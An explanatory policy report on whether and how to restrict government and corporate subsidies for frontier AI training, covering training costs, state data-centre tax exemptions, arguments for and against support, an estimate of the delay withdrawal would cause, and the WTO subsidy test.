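# Restricting government and corporate subsidies for frontier AI training

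## How frontier AI training is paid for and who supports it

Frontier AI training is the computation that produces, or substantially improves, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. A small number of companies do it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and a single training run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Governments lower that cost with tax breaks, cheap credit, land, power, free computing time and purchases of shares. Large technology companies also lower it when they give AI developers money, computing power or guarantees on terms that an unconnected firm would not offer. Whether the law should restrict any of this support became a subject of debate in US politics during 2026. Most of the measures that legislators have adopted or proposed so far concern data centres or the rescue of failing AI companies, and few mention training.

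### Training and inference

A frontier AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, and training sets their values. Thousands of chips process text, code and images for weeks or months. At each step, the model predicts a fragment of this data, and software measures the error and slightly adjusts every number to reduce it. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, and software adjusts the numbers to make the approaches that succeeded more likely.

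A model's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning single additions or multiplications, used to train it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run in its records is that of Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, at roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP. There are few public estimates for the flagship models of late 2026, which may well have used more.

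Inference is the use of a finished model to answer requests, which leaves the numbers inside the model unchanged. In training, all the chips have to finish one step before any of them can begin the next, so a slow chip holds up the rest. Separate inference requests don't need this coordination. According to Tom's Hardware, xAI's Colossus 1 data centre was inefficient for training because it contained several generations of chips, so Anthropic now uses it for inference instead. xAI's newer Colossus 2 has only one generation of chips.

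Training is often hard to separate from inference, which makes it difficult to write a rule that depends on the distinction. Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models on the same three families of chips, from Amazon, Google and Nvidia. Reinforcement learning makes the separation harder still, because the model learns from answers it produces, and producing them is inference. An inspector walking through a data centre usually couldn't tell whether the machines were training a model or running one.

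### What the money buys

Hardware is the largest cost. A 2024 Epoch AI study of up to 45 models found that hardware, including the equipment that links the chips together, made up 47 to 67 per cent of the cost of developing models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, counting experiments as well as the final training run. Research staff accounted for most of the rest, and electricity for a few per cent. Developers also pay to license data and to generate it with other models. The study also found that the hardware and energy cost of the final run alone had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016.

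The best public figure for the cost of a single leading run is again Grok 4's, which Epoch AI put at about $490 million, more than nine times its estimate for Meta's Llama 3, according to the short news item *Grok 4 was one of the most expensive AI models to train*. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's database to chart the costliest run to date up to July 2026, when the record was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times what GPT-4 cost in 2023. These are outsiders' estimates and could be some way off.

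The arithmetic behind such estimates is simple, and it shows where a subsidy enters. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

cost = training compute ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The compute cost of a training run is the number of chip-hours it needs multiplied by the price of a chip-hour. To find the chip-hours, divide the run's total operations by the number a chip performs in an hour, which is its peak speed per second times 3,600 times utilisation (the share of peak speed it reaches in practice). A run of 10^25 operations on the Nvidia chip that Denain and Wu assume, which peaks at 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, needs about 9.4 million chip-hours at 30 per cent utilisation. That costs about $19 million at $2 per chip-hour, or $14 million at $1.50. Frontier developers use newer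 chips and get more out of each hour, so these figures do not scale up directly. Cheap power, free land and low-interest loans all lower the price of a chip-hour. A developer with a fixed budget that pays a quarter less per chip-hour can train with a third more compute.

The final training run is only the last stage of a longer process. Developers first test ideas at small scale, generate synthetic data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of that went into the final runs of released models. For two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, they estimate that the share was 23 and 12 per cent. These estimates cover only three companies and have wide margins of error, though the pattern held across two countries and very different budgets. A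 rule that counted only final runs would miss most of the spending needed to develop a frontier model.

### Who pays

Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing gives the fullest view so far of one developer's accounts. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. At most 27 per cent of that went on serving paying customers. The outlet estimates that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and the company's internal use of Claude. Anthropic does not disclose how it divides the total.

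Customers now pay for much of this. Anthropic's revenue for the same six months was $16.3 billion, although it still made an operating loss of $693 million. It can cover losses with money from investors. According to the prospectus, as quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still held most of it in cash and short-term investments.

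Some of Anthropic's investors are also its suppliers. Amazon has invested about $18 billion and Google about $23 billion, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports, and Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's computing and $114.5 billion on Google's. The chipmaker Broadcom backs the debt of separate companies that buy chips and rent them to Anthropic; the first of these deals raised $35 billion. OpenAI has relied just as heavily on Microsoft, an early investor. If the leaked accounts used in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* are right, OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion, and close to half of that went to Microsoft. Critics call such arrangements circular financing, a claim that needs to be tested separately.

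The developers are backed by hyperscalers, companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google that run very large data centres and sell or use their computing power. Hyperscalers spend far more than the developers do. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*, a US white paper of August 2026 that proposes taxing the centres' receipts, puts hyperscaler spending on data centres at roughly $700 billion in 2026. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up company forecasts from October and gets a slightly higher total of $720 to $740 billion for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, also counts SpaceX, which now includes xAI, and puts the total at as much as $828 billion.

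These totals cover capital spending of every kind, not just training. Of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter, only $51.1 billion was for its cloud business. Even the spending on AI chips covers inference and ordinary cloud services as well as training. The estimated cost of the Grok 4 training run is about 0.06 per cent of $828 billion.

Fitzgerald also quotes Google as saying that about 65 per cent of its technical spending in the quarter went on servers and networking, which have useful lives of around six years, and the other 35 per cent on data centres, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years. A tax break on a data centre can therefore support several generations of models that nobody had thought of when the legislature approved it.

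Spending in the boom is also beginning to exceed the cash the companies generate. Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $556.9 billion on capital projects between January and September and took in $542.9 billion from operations, according to a Reuters analysis in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout*. That had not happened since 2011. Companies that have to borrow benefit more from a public guarantee than those that pay from their profits.

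### One dollar from the treasury

Very little public support is explicitly designated for AI training. In November 2025, for example, the US government backed a $1 billion loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which is to supply power to Microsoft's AI data centres. The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms*, a campaign page, lists the loan among the ways Washington already props up the industry. The plant's owner has to repay the loan, so the support is what it saves by borrowing more cheaply than it otherwise could.

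The power company receives the dollar first and can keep it as profit or pass it on by charging less for electricity. If it passes the dollar on, the next recipient is whoever runs the data centre. According to the Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff, one firm may own a centre, another operate it and a third use it. A hyperscaler may own no part of the centre but guarantee, before construction starts, that it will lease every server for years. Under each contract between these firms, one of them may keep the dollar instead of passing it on.

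Any saving that remains reaches the cloud company, which sells computing to thousands of customers. Anthropic is one of Microsoft's customers and has committed to buy at least $44.9 billion of capacity by 2033. No public document links Three Mile Island's electricity to Anthropic's chips, so the rest of this route is only an illustration, though a typical one. Anthropic adds the capacity to what its prospectus calls "a single, shared resource across all workloads". On the Tom's Hardware estimate, at least 66 cents of the dollar would go to training, research and internal use. If Anthropic's final training runs took the same share of research computing as OpenAI's did in 2024, about seven cents would go to the run that produces a named model. Because that share comes from another company and an earlier year, the true figure could easily be double or half.

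No one on this route had to mention training in writing. The loan officer financed a power station, and the cloud company sold chip-hours. Only the developer decided what the chips would do, possibly week by week, long after the government had signed.

### The forms support takes

*The Big AI State*, a January 2026 policy brief by Chen from the research institute Data & Society, surveys what the US government does for the AI industry. Most of the public examples below come from it. The company examples mainly concern Anthropic, because its prospectus makes it the best-documented case.

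| Form | Example from a government | Counterpart from a company |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | US CHIPS and Science Act awards for chip factories | Free cloud credits, such as Google's for start-ups |
| Tax relief | Immediate write-off of data-centre equipment in the US | None; a price discount comes closest |
| Loans and guarantees | $1 billion loan for Three Mile Island | Broadcom's backing for debt that buys Anthropic's chips |
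| Land | Four US Energy Department sites for data centres | Comes bundled into cloud contracts |
| Power | Permission for private reactors on Energy Department land | Comes bundled into cloud contracts |
| Computing | Time on European Union supercomputers for start-ups | Microsoft's cloud capacity for Anthropic |
| Purchasing | Pentagon contract for MP Materials' magnets at double the market rate | Amazon, Google and Microsoft reselling Claude |
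| Equity | 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, for $8.9 billion | Google's stake in Anthropic |

Not every arrangement in the table is a subsidy. Anthropic pays Microsoft for computing capacity, for example, and a contract at the market price is a purchase. The legal tests for a subsidy depend on whether the recipient got better terms than the market would have offered. Most of the public support in the table goes to activities far removed from AI training. MP Materials mines rare earths, and Intel makes chips for all kinds of uses. In the only row where a government provides computing power directly, the recipients are mostly researchers and small firms, and frontier companies train their models elsewhere.

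Some help fits none of the table's rows. The Trump administration has told agencies to exempt data-centre projects from environmental review where they can, which saves developers time and costs the treasury nothing. It has also exempted computer equipment from import tariffs, which Chen, citing an outside estimate, says cost the federal budget $19 billion in 2025. That is more than twice the price of the Intel stake, but it attracted far less attention. Chen still calls the public sums modest so far, which seems fair next to private spending of $700 billion or more in a year.

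### Two meanings of "corporate subsidies"

In everyday political use, "corporate subsidies" means public money given to companies, such as a state's tax exemption for a data centre. It can also mean support given by companies, as when a cloud provider supplies chips to an AI developer below cost. This report covers both, since either can make the same training run cheaper, and companies might fill the gap if a government restricted only its own support. The two raise different legal problems, so this report uses "subsidy" for support from a government or public body that gives an advantage the market would not, and "corporate support" for help from one company to an AI developer on terms that an unconnected party would not offer.

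Anyone who wants to restrict government or corporate support for frontier AI training has to decide first which support to restrict, since most of it also pays for things few people object to. They then have to define the support and the training precisely enough that a tax office or a court could apply the definitions to a loan for a power station. They also have to keep the definitions current as the industry's financing changes. In the typical deal of 2026, a chipmaker backs the debt of a company that exists only to rent out chips, an arrangement that would have been unusual a few years earlier.

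## The arguments for and against restricting support

Opponents of public support for AI make four main arguments. Support may waste money on projects that companies would have paid for themselves. It may speed up an activity whose risks fall on other people. It may entrench a handful of companies. Governments that outbid one another may all end up poorer. The waste argument weakens and the safety argument strengthens as additionality rises, meaning the extent to which support causes activity that would not have happened without it. Most of the available evidence on additionality concerns American state tax breaks for data centres, so it is only indirect evidence about training.

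### Paying for what companies would build anyway

The waste argument is that a tax break costs the public money just as a grant does, that most recipients would have built the same data centre without help, and that the state has better uses for the money. If all three claims are true, the state should stop offering the tax break.

Virginia's sales-tax exemption for data centres now costs the state $1.9 billion a year, according to a column in Cardinal News (2026). At least 14 states do not disclose what they lose to such exemptions, according to the watchdog Good Jobs First (cited in Fortune, 2026).

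Estimates of additionality vary widely, and the highest comes from Virginia. JLARC, the state legislature's auditor, estimated in *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019) that the tax exemption had induced up to 90 per cent of the economic activity of the data centres using it. Because JLARC could not observe what companies would have done without the exemption, it calculated that the tax saving equalled 21 per cent of the centres' operating costs over 20 years. It then estimated the effect of an incentive that large using a scale that the economist Timothy Bartik had developed from incentives across the country. JLARC warned that this method ignores every other reason for choosing a site.

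The 21 per cent also looks high. Virginia's sales tax is at most 7 per cent, so an exemption cannot save more than that on any purchase, and the comparison probably left out much of what the centres spend on equipment. In JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), the same auditors put the initial saving on a typical new building at $9 million to $15.5 million, which is 4 or 5 per cent of the $250 million to $325 million cost. They still thought the exemption affected location decisions, but said it was impossible to determine precisely how much.

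Georgia's evaluators borrowed the 90 per cent figure in 2022, when they had no data of their own. For *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025), Justice and Shepherd had state records on 34 data centres and a national database of the rest. Using an econometric model, they attributed only 30 per cent of data-centre construction in Georgia to the exemption. They took the same approach to Minnesota in *Tax Expenditure Evaluation* (2025) and found that the share fell from 50 per cent in 2013 to 24 per cent in 2024. The model accounts for competing exemptions in neighbouring states.

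These lower figures are closer to what economists find elsewhere. Bartik's *'But For' Percentages* (2018) reviewed 34 estimates from 30 studies and concluded that typical incentives change the decisions of between 2 and 25 per cent of the companies that receive them. The effect may be smaller still for the largest operators. *New evidence on data center employment effects*, a 2026 Brookings research brief by Dany Bahar and Greg Wright, puts state incentives at about 2 per cent of construction investment in counties with hyperscale data centres, and concludes that power, land and fibre-optic cable decide where those centres go. None of these estimates is very solid, but 30 per cent is a much better guess than 90. If 30 per cent is right, about $70 of every $100 that Georgia forgoes subsidises data centres that would exist anyway.

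It is less clear whether the state has better uses for the money. For Georgia, Justice and Shepherd project that each dollar forgone between 2018 and 2030 will add $2.86 to the state's economic output, against $1.32 if the state collected the dollar and spent it on public services. For Minnesota, the exemption's figure is lower, at $0.98 against $1.19 for public spending. Most of the economic benefit comes during construction, but the exemption also covers replacement servers, which companies buy every few years. Minnesota gave up $68.7 million in 2024, a year in which Justice and Shepherd attribute no construction to the exemption. States also recover only part of the revenue they forgo. JLARC puts Virginia's return at 48 cents of state revenue per dollar, and Georgia's figures for 2025 work out to about 9 cents.

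Some tax specialists reject the argument's starting point. They hold that a sales tax should fall on final consumption and not on business equipment. The Tax Foundation, a think tank, treats data-centre exemptions as consistent with that principle. The libertarian Reason Foundation argues in *Texas’ data center tax exemptions are good tax policy* that the exemptions are sound however much building they induce, since Texas has exempted manufacturers' machinery for decades. This is a good defence of Texas, but it works less well for Virginia, where a data centre normally has to represent an investment of $150 million and 50 new jobs to qualify, so a small firm with its own server room gets no exemption.

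### Moving a data centre or adding one

An additionality of 30 per cent in Georgia means that the state would have fewer data centres without its exemption, but not necessarily that the United States would. Some of the missing centres would have been built in Alabama or Tennessee instead, and their move would not reduce the total amount of AI training.

Virginia's figures have the same limit. On the assumption of 90 per cent, JLARC estimated that the exemption brought the state an average of 7,665 jobs and $1.3 billion in output a year between 2010 and 2017. Company representatives told the auditors that the exemption had decided the choice between sites with similar costs, which means the companies were choosing where to put projects that would go ahead somewhere. Every state bordering Virginia also offered an incentive.

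Suppose that 100 data centres use Virginia's exemption and 90 of them came because of it. If 80 of those 90 would otherwise have gone to another state, the exemption added 10 to the national total. The figure of 80 is invented, because the auditors were advising Virginia and did not estimate how many centres the country as a whole would have lost without the exemption.

Predictions about repeal show the same confusion. When Virginia's Senate voted in 2026 to end the exemption, the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said this would "effectively halt investment", the Associated Press reported. Richard Stuart, a Republican state senator, said it would not slow the industry "one iota". Both were talking about building in Virginia. *End of tax breaks could redraw US data center map* (Donnellan, 2026) is also about where operators build.

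Training is easier to move than most computing. A data centre that serves customers often has to be near them, but JLARC notes that one used for training AI models can be remote. A state that withdraws its support will therefore tend to lose training to other states without much reducing the total amount of training. Under a national restriction, companies could move training only to other countries, which is harder but still feasible.

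### Paying to speed up a risk

The safety argument begins with the claim that training the most capable models creates risks for people who have no say in it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper, is concerned with both systems that could cause catastrophic harm directly and weaker ones that could help to build them. Developers bear only part of that risk, so they train more than they would if they bore all of it. Support makes training cheaper still, so dangerous models arrive sooner. Economists usually recommend taxing an activity that harms outsiders, so a government that accepts these premises should at least stop subsidising training.

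Many people reject the claim about risk or think the benefits to outsiders are larger. Even if the claim is right, the safety argument holds only if support substantially increases the amount of training, and that assumption conflicts with the waste argument.

The waste and safety arguments apply most strongly to different subsidies. Take two hypothetical programmes that each cost $100 million. A tax exemption for hyperscalers has an additionality of 10 per cent, meaning that only 10 per cent of the money supports activity that would not have happened anyway. A public loan guarantee for a developer that no bank would otherwise finance has an additionality of 90 per cent. On the waste argument, the exemption is worse, because $90 million of it changed nothing, while the guarantee did what it was meant to do. On the safety argument, the guarantee is worse, because it pays for training that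 would not have happened otherwise, while the exemption is close to harmless. An opponent can therefore call the same tax break partly wasteful and partly dangerous, but the more wasteful it is, the less training it adds.

### How much time a withdrawal would buy

A rough calculation shows how large the safety effect of withdrawing ordinary support might be. Suppose that support covers 8 per cent of the cost of training compute. Without it, developers pay 1 ÷ 0.92, or about 1.09 times as much. An elasticity of 1 means that the compute they buy falls in the same proportion, to 92 per cent of what it would have been. This is what happens if a developer has a fixed budget. If the compute used in the largest runs grows fourfold a year, growth makes up the difference in about 20 days:

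delay in days = 365 × elasticity × ln(1 ÷ (1 − support share)) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

With these numbers, the formula gives a delay of 22 days. Fourfold growth roughly matches Belfield's (2024) projection in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the largest run in 2030 could use 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4. With Epoch AI's estimate of fivefold growth, the delay is 19 days.

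| Assumptions | Delay |
|---|---|
| Support 8%, elasticity 1, growth fourfold | 22 days |
| Growth fivefold | 19 days |
| Growth threefold | 28 days |
| Elasticity 0.5 | 11 days |
| Elasticity 2 | 44 days |
| Support 2% | 5 days |
| Support 20% | 59 days |
| Support 20%, elasticity 2, growth threefold | 148 days |

Rows that change one assumption use the top row's values for the other two. The 8 per cent figure is high for state tax breaks alone. The Brookings figure for hyperscale counties is 2 per cent, and JLARC's figures for a new building imply 4 or 5 per cent. Local tax breaks add a little. Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025) describes a typical complex, worth more than $2 billion, that would save $5.9 million on a property-tax bill of $33.6 million. Cheap credit and federal tax relief could make up the rest of the 8 per cent.

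The elasticity is a guess. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) use a simple model in which a company weighs better performance against the cost of compute. The company chooses an amount of compute equal to (k ÷ a)^(1/(k+1)), where a is the cost per operation and k describes how quickly extra compute improves performance. This implies an elasticity of 1/(k+1), which is always below 1. They built the model for inference and did not fit it to data, so it is only weak evidence that the true delay may be shorter.

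The formula also assumes that compute falls once and then grows as fast as before. If withdrawing support slowed growth from fivefold to 4.5-fold a year, for instance, developers would need 73 more days to reach 100 times today's compute, and the delay would keep growing. Because the formula treats all support as a discount, it can also understate the effect of a guarantee or a rescue, which may determine whether a developer can raise money at all.

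Withdrawing support would also delay model capabilities by less than it delays compute. Developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less compute, and Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Combined with fivefold growth in compute, these efficiency gains cut the base-case delay to between 5 and 11 days. All these figures assume that every government withdraws its support together, and the delay is close to zero if one state acts alone.

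A delay of three weeks at most does little for safety. Supporters of the safety argument can reply that withdrawing support costs the public nothing, and that it makes little sense for a government to pay for a risk it also spends money to reduce. That is fair, but it is mainly an argument about consistency. The safety case is stronger against the rarer kinds of support that decide whether a training run takes place.

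### Helping the largest companies

The entrenchment argument is that only a few companies can afford frontier training, that support goes mainly to them, and that the public suffers when few firms control the technology. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that competing with the leaders would take tens of billions of dollars in chips. They also ask what checks would remain on a handful of companies that developed human-level AI.

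Virginia provides good evidence that support goes to the largest firms. About 30 data-centre companies and their tenants claimed its exemption in fiscal 2023 and saved $928.6 million, according to JLARC. The average saving was about $31 million per company, but the median was $5.4 million because a few companies saved far more than the rest.

Withdrawing the exemption could still hurt the wrong firms. Incentives are tiny compared with investment in hyperscale counties, but Brookings puts them at 62 per cent of investment in counties with colocation centres, whose owners rent space to other companies. Losing the tax break would barely affect Amazon, but it might stop a colocation company from building. A legislature could avoid this by capping what each company may claim. Even then, the effect on concentration would probably be small because, as Belfield points out, no start-up or university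 can afford frontier training, with or without subsidies. The argument about concentration is stronger against a deal that a government makes with one developer and refuses to its rivals.

### The subsidy race

The last argument is about governments' incentives. Suppose two countries compete to host data centres worth a total of $12 billion to their hosts. If neither offers a subsidy, they split the centres and gain $6 billion each. A subsidy programme costs $4 billion. A country that subsidises alone attracts every centre and gains $8 billion after the cost of the programme, while the other gets nothing. If both subsidise, neither has an advantage, so they split the centres again and each keeps only $2 billion. The table shows country A's result first, in billions of dollars.

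| | B does not subsidise | B subsidises |
|---|---|---|
| A does not subsidise | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| A subsidises | 8, 0 | 2, 2 |

A gains by subsidising whatever B does, since it gets 8 rather than 6 if B does not subsidise and 2 rather than 0 if B does. B faces the same choice, so both subsidise and end up with 2, although both would prefer the 6 they would get if neither did. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and in this model it arises whenever a subsidy costs less than half of what the centres are worth. Bown (2024), in *Modern Industrial Policy and the World Trade Organization*, explains that in the dominant economic account, the trade body is a way for governments to escape such a dilemma by coordinating their policies.

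The behaviour of American states has largely matched the predictions in the table. In 2008, Virginia became the seventh state to exempt data centres from sales tax. It widened the exemption in 2010, partly to compete with North Carolina, which had just attracted Google and Apple. By JLARC's count, 28 states had some form of exemption in 2019, and 34 had one by 2024. The falling additionality in Minnesota fits the same pattern. The state kept paying while its neighbours' offers cancelled out more of the effect.

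The table assumes that subsidies only change where data centres are built. If joint subsidies also led to new building worth more than 4 to each country, both would be better off subsidising. Countries that buy the product can also gain. Bown notes that a foreign subsidy that lowers import prices helps consumers more than it immediately hurts local producers. So a subsidy race is wasteful only if the extra activity is small or harmful. The evidence suggests that it is small for hyperscale data centres.

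A country that restricts subsidies alone sees its payoff fall from 2 to 0, so no country has a reason to go first. The subsidy-race argument therefore supports a federal law that binds all states, or an agreement between countries, but gives a single state no reason to act alone.

### China, research and the conditions attached to aid

The most influential objection in Washington is that the United States would fall behind China, which supports its own developers. If withdrawing support slows American developers by the estimated 20 days, any lead they have shrinks by about 20 days. Critics can hardly dismiss that delay as too short to make anyone safer and also claim that it would lose the race, while supporters who think it matters for safety have to accept that it might matter for the race too.

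A country that withdraws support alone slows only its own companies. Barnett accepts that a country that slows its AI development alone risks falling behind its rivals, and concludes that lasting restraint needs international verification. Scarcity can also make developers more efficient, as Bornstein and Bedi argue happened to the Chinese developer DeepSeek when the United States limited chip exports. If American developers responded to higher costs in the same way, withdrawing support would delay them even less.

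A second defence of support is that research benefits people other than those who pay for it. Workers take what they learn to new employers, and a strong software industry makes its customers more productive. Where this happens, a subsidy can leave a country better off. Bown describes two tests for subsidies. A subsidy passes the Mill test if the industry will eventually survive without help, and the Bastable test if the future benefits, discounted for the wait, will exceed the cost of the policy. Tax breaks for Romanian IT workers from 2001 helped the country's software industry grow and benefited the businesses that used its products, so they probably pass the Mill test. Few studies have applied the Bastable test to any programme.

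Frontier AI already seems to pass the Mill test. Private spending on its data centres far exceeds public support, which weakens the case for continuing it. The form of support matters too. The standard advice is to subsidise whatever produces the wider benefit, but a sales-tax exemption subsidises buying servers, whether or not anyone learns anything from them. The local benefits of data centres also look modest. Brookings finds that a county's first large data centre raises data-processing employment by 56 per cent over a decade, but a typical county gains only 100 to 200 jobs across all the sectors measured, and wages do not change.

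Support also gives governments something to bargain with. About 90 per cent of Virginia's data-centre industry uses the exemption, and JLARC suggests that the state could use it to encourage companies to address problems such as energy use. This would work even if the exemption had no effect on where companies build, because they would still accept some conditions to keep the money. But a company will refuse any condition that costs more than the support is worth. For a typical new building in Virginia, the support is at first worth no more than $15.5 million, which might pay for cleaner generators but would not persuade a developer to give up a frontier model.

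Belfield goes much further and proposes that the United States and its allies carry out frontier training through a public-private partnership, in high-security facilities. A ban on subsidies would rule out this plan, in which the state would get control in return for its support. But Belfield's main source of leverage is access to advanced chips. A government can put conditions on that access, or require safety measures by law, without paying anyone. Losing the conditions attached to aid is therefore a serious drawback only where a government can't pass such a law.

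### Limiting training directly

If the aim is safety, a government could limit dangerous training directly. Barnett describes a regime in which states ban training runs above a set amount of compute. They would also move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that would let developers get around the threshold. Other states would check that they complied. People could keep using existing models.

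A ban on training above a compute threshold does not depend on how developers respond to prices. A company with billions in cash can pay more if it loses an 8 per cent discount, but a ban would still apply to it. However, a ban is far harder to set up and maintain than the withdrawal of a subsidy, which takes one vote in a legislature and saves money. Barnett lists ways a ban could fail, including smuggled chips, training spread across many small clusters, and states that refuse inspection. Algorithmic progress is the most persistent problem, because the threshold has to fall as fast as efficiency improves. If a dangerous model needs 10^27 operations today, a threefold improvement in efficiency over a year would lower that to about 3 × 10^26, and a sixtyfold improvement would lower it to less than 2 × 10^25.

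Tradable permits are another option. Bornstein and Bedi propose a scheme in which a public body gives each large AI company free computing allowances, and efficient companies can sell the ones they don't use. A company's allowance is its output multiplied by an efficiency benchmark and an adjustment factor. In their model, the price of an allowance raises the cost of each operation, so companies use fewer operations.

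Their cap covers inference but not training. They fear that a cap on all computing for AI development would be "harsh, unrealistic, and detrimental to state-of-the-art research", and they care mainly about emissions and access for smaller firms. Because allowances rise with a company's output, the total number of allowances could also grow with the industry. Tradable permits for training would have a more basic problem. Permits suit carbon dioxide because a tonne does the same damage whoever emits it. The danger from training depends much more on the largest run, and a company could buy permits from many others and use them all on one model. A limit on the size of each run would prevent this.

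Direct limits and subsidy limits can also work together. Barnett expects restraint to become politically harder as companies invest heavily on the assumption that AI will keep improving, and public money adds to those investments. However, the safety and entrenchment arguments conflict over how concentrated computing power should be. Barnett wants governments to discourage direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and steer those buyers towards the cloud, because a few large data centres are easier to monitor, while critics of entrenchment want computing power spread more widely.

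Few people seem to have proposed limiting subsidies for AI training on safety grounds. Barnett's recommendations include public money for research on monitoring chips but no limit on support for training. The AI Now Institute urges the US government to refuse the industry a bailout, but does not base its case on catastrophic risk. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March 2026 comes closer. It would pause the construction of large AI data centres, regardless of who pays for them, until Congress passes laws on AI safety, workers and the environment. People who expect a catastrophe probably want more than a few weeks' delay, which may explain why they have concentrated on direct limits.

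### Exemptions for universities and safety research

Support for university computing is the easiest to defend. A laboratory that receives free computing time could rarely have bought as much itself, so little of the subsidy replaces money it would have spent anyway. The support also reaches people shut out by the cost of computing. Bornstein and Bedi point to an academic brain drain, with nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs going into industry in 2023. The amounts can also be small. A project limited to 10^24 operations would use one five-hundredth of the compute of Grok 4 and cost about $1.9 million, assuming the chip and $2 hourly price that Denain and Wu use.

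Small projects can still affect the frontier, because when academics publish a better method, the leading companies adopt it at a much larger scale. A university that found a way to halve the cost of training would do more to speed up frontier AI than the 8 per cent discount in the delay estimate. Barnett's regime would restrict research of this kind wherever it took place. Subsidy limits meant to improve safety therefore need to take into account what a project studies as well as its size, while a size limit is enough to address concerns about waste or entrenchment.

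Much safety research needs no frontier training. Engineers can develop ways to monitor chips without training a large model, and outside evaluators mostly need access to existing models. The difficult case is a developer that trains a frontier model, studies its behaviour and describes the whole run as safety research. An exemption for safety research could exclude such runs by covering only independent institutions, limiting the compute for each project, and barring recipients from selling the models they train. Some useful work inside companies would then lose support, but companies that can pay for a frontier run can also pay to study the model's safety.

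## What counts as a government subsidy

A law against subsidies needs a test that separates them from ordinary government business. The best-known test is in the World Trade Organization (WTO) subsidies agreement, one of the WTO's *Multilateral Agreements On Trade In Goods*. Support falls under the agreement's rules if it is a financial contribution by a government, gives the recipient a benefit, and is specific to certain companies, industries or regions. The rules cover trade in goods and have little direct application to AI services, but a legislature can borrow the test for its own law.

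### The three parts of the test

A financial contribution is the act of support, and Article 1 lists its forms. A government can provide money through a grant, a loan or a purchase of shares, or promise to provide it, for example through a guarantee. It can give up revenue that is "otherwise due", provide goods or services other than general infrastructure, or buy goods. It can also direct a private company to do any of these things. The $1 billion federal loan for Three Mile Island meets this part of the test. The Trump administration's exemption of data-centre projects from environmental review does not, because the government hands over nothing and gives up no revenue.

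A benefit is the amount by which the recipient is better off than on market terms. Article 14 sets the benchmarks that officials use to calculate countervailing duties, which are import duties that offset a foreign subsidy. For a loan, the benchmark is what the company would pay on a comparable commercial loan that it could get. For goods and services, it is an adequate price under prevailing market conditions in the country. If a government rents computing to an AI developer at $1 per chip-hour when cloud companies charge $2, the benefit is $1 per chip-hour. Buying shares in the developer on the same terms as private investors confers no benefit, even if the shares later collapse.

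The loan benchmark works worst for a developer that no bank would finance, because officials have no commercial loan to compare with and must construct an interest rate. Under the safety argument, government loans to such developers are also the kind of support that matters most.

None of the benchmarks depends on whether the support changed what the company did (additionality). A tax break for a data centre gives the company its full benefit even if the company would have built the data centre anyway. A government that wants to cut only wasteful support, or only support that adds training, needs a further test.

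Under Article 2, support is specific if the law explicitly limits it to certain enterprises or industries, as Virginia's data-centre exemption does. It is normally not specific if the law sets neutral criteria and everyone who meets them qualifies automatically. The federal write-off for business equipment is an example. Under a July 2025 law, companies can deduct the full cost of equipment in the first year if they bought it after 19 January 2025. The law does not mention data centres, as Hudak points out in *Are Taxpayers Helping to Finance America’s Data Center Boom*.

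### The value of support for $10 billion of chips

Suppose a profitable company buys $10 billion of AI chips. At the federal tax rate of 21 per cent, deducting their cost eventually saves it $2.1 billion in tax, with or without the immediate write-off. The write-off only brings the saving forward. The ordinary five-year schedule allows deductions of 20, 32, 19.2, 11.52, 11.52 and 5.76 per cent of the price, spread over six tax years because the first counts as half a year. If the company discounts future money at 8 per cent a year and takes the first deduction at once, those deductions are worth 87.6 cents today per dollar of chips. The immediate write-off is worth the full dollar:

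benefit = $10 billion × 0.21 × (1 − 0.876) = $260 million

The result falls to $140 million at a discount rate of 4 per cent and rises to $364 million at 12 per cent. A company without taxable profits gains little until it makes some, so the write-off helps Microsoft or Google more than a developer that is losing money.

A sales-tax exemption is simpler. At 5.3 per cent, the rate in much of Virginia, the company saves $530 million when it buys the chips. If it had paid the tax, it could have deducted it from its federal taxable profits, so the exemption is worth about $419 million after federal tax. The company saves again each time it replaces its servers. Companies are likely to replace the servers in a cutting-edge data centre within three years, according to *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies*, Walczak's July 2026 paper for the National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes.

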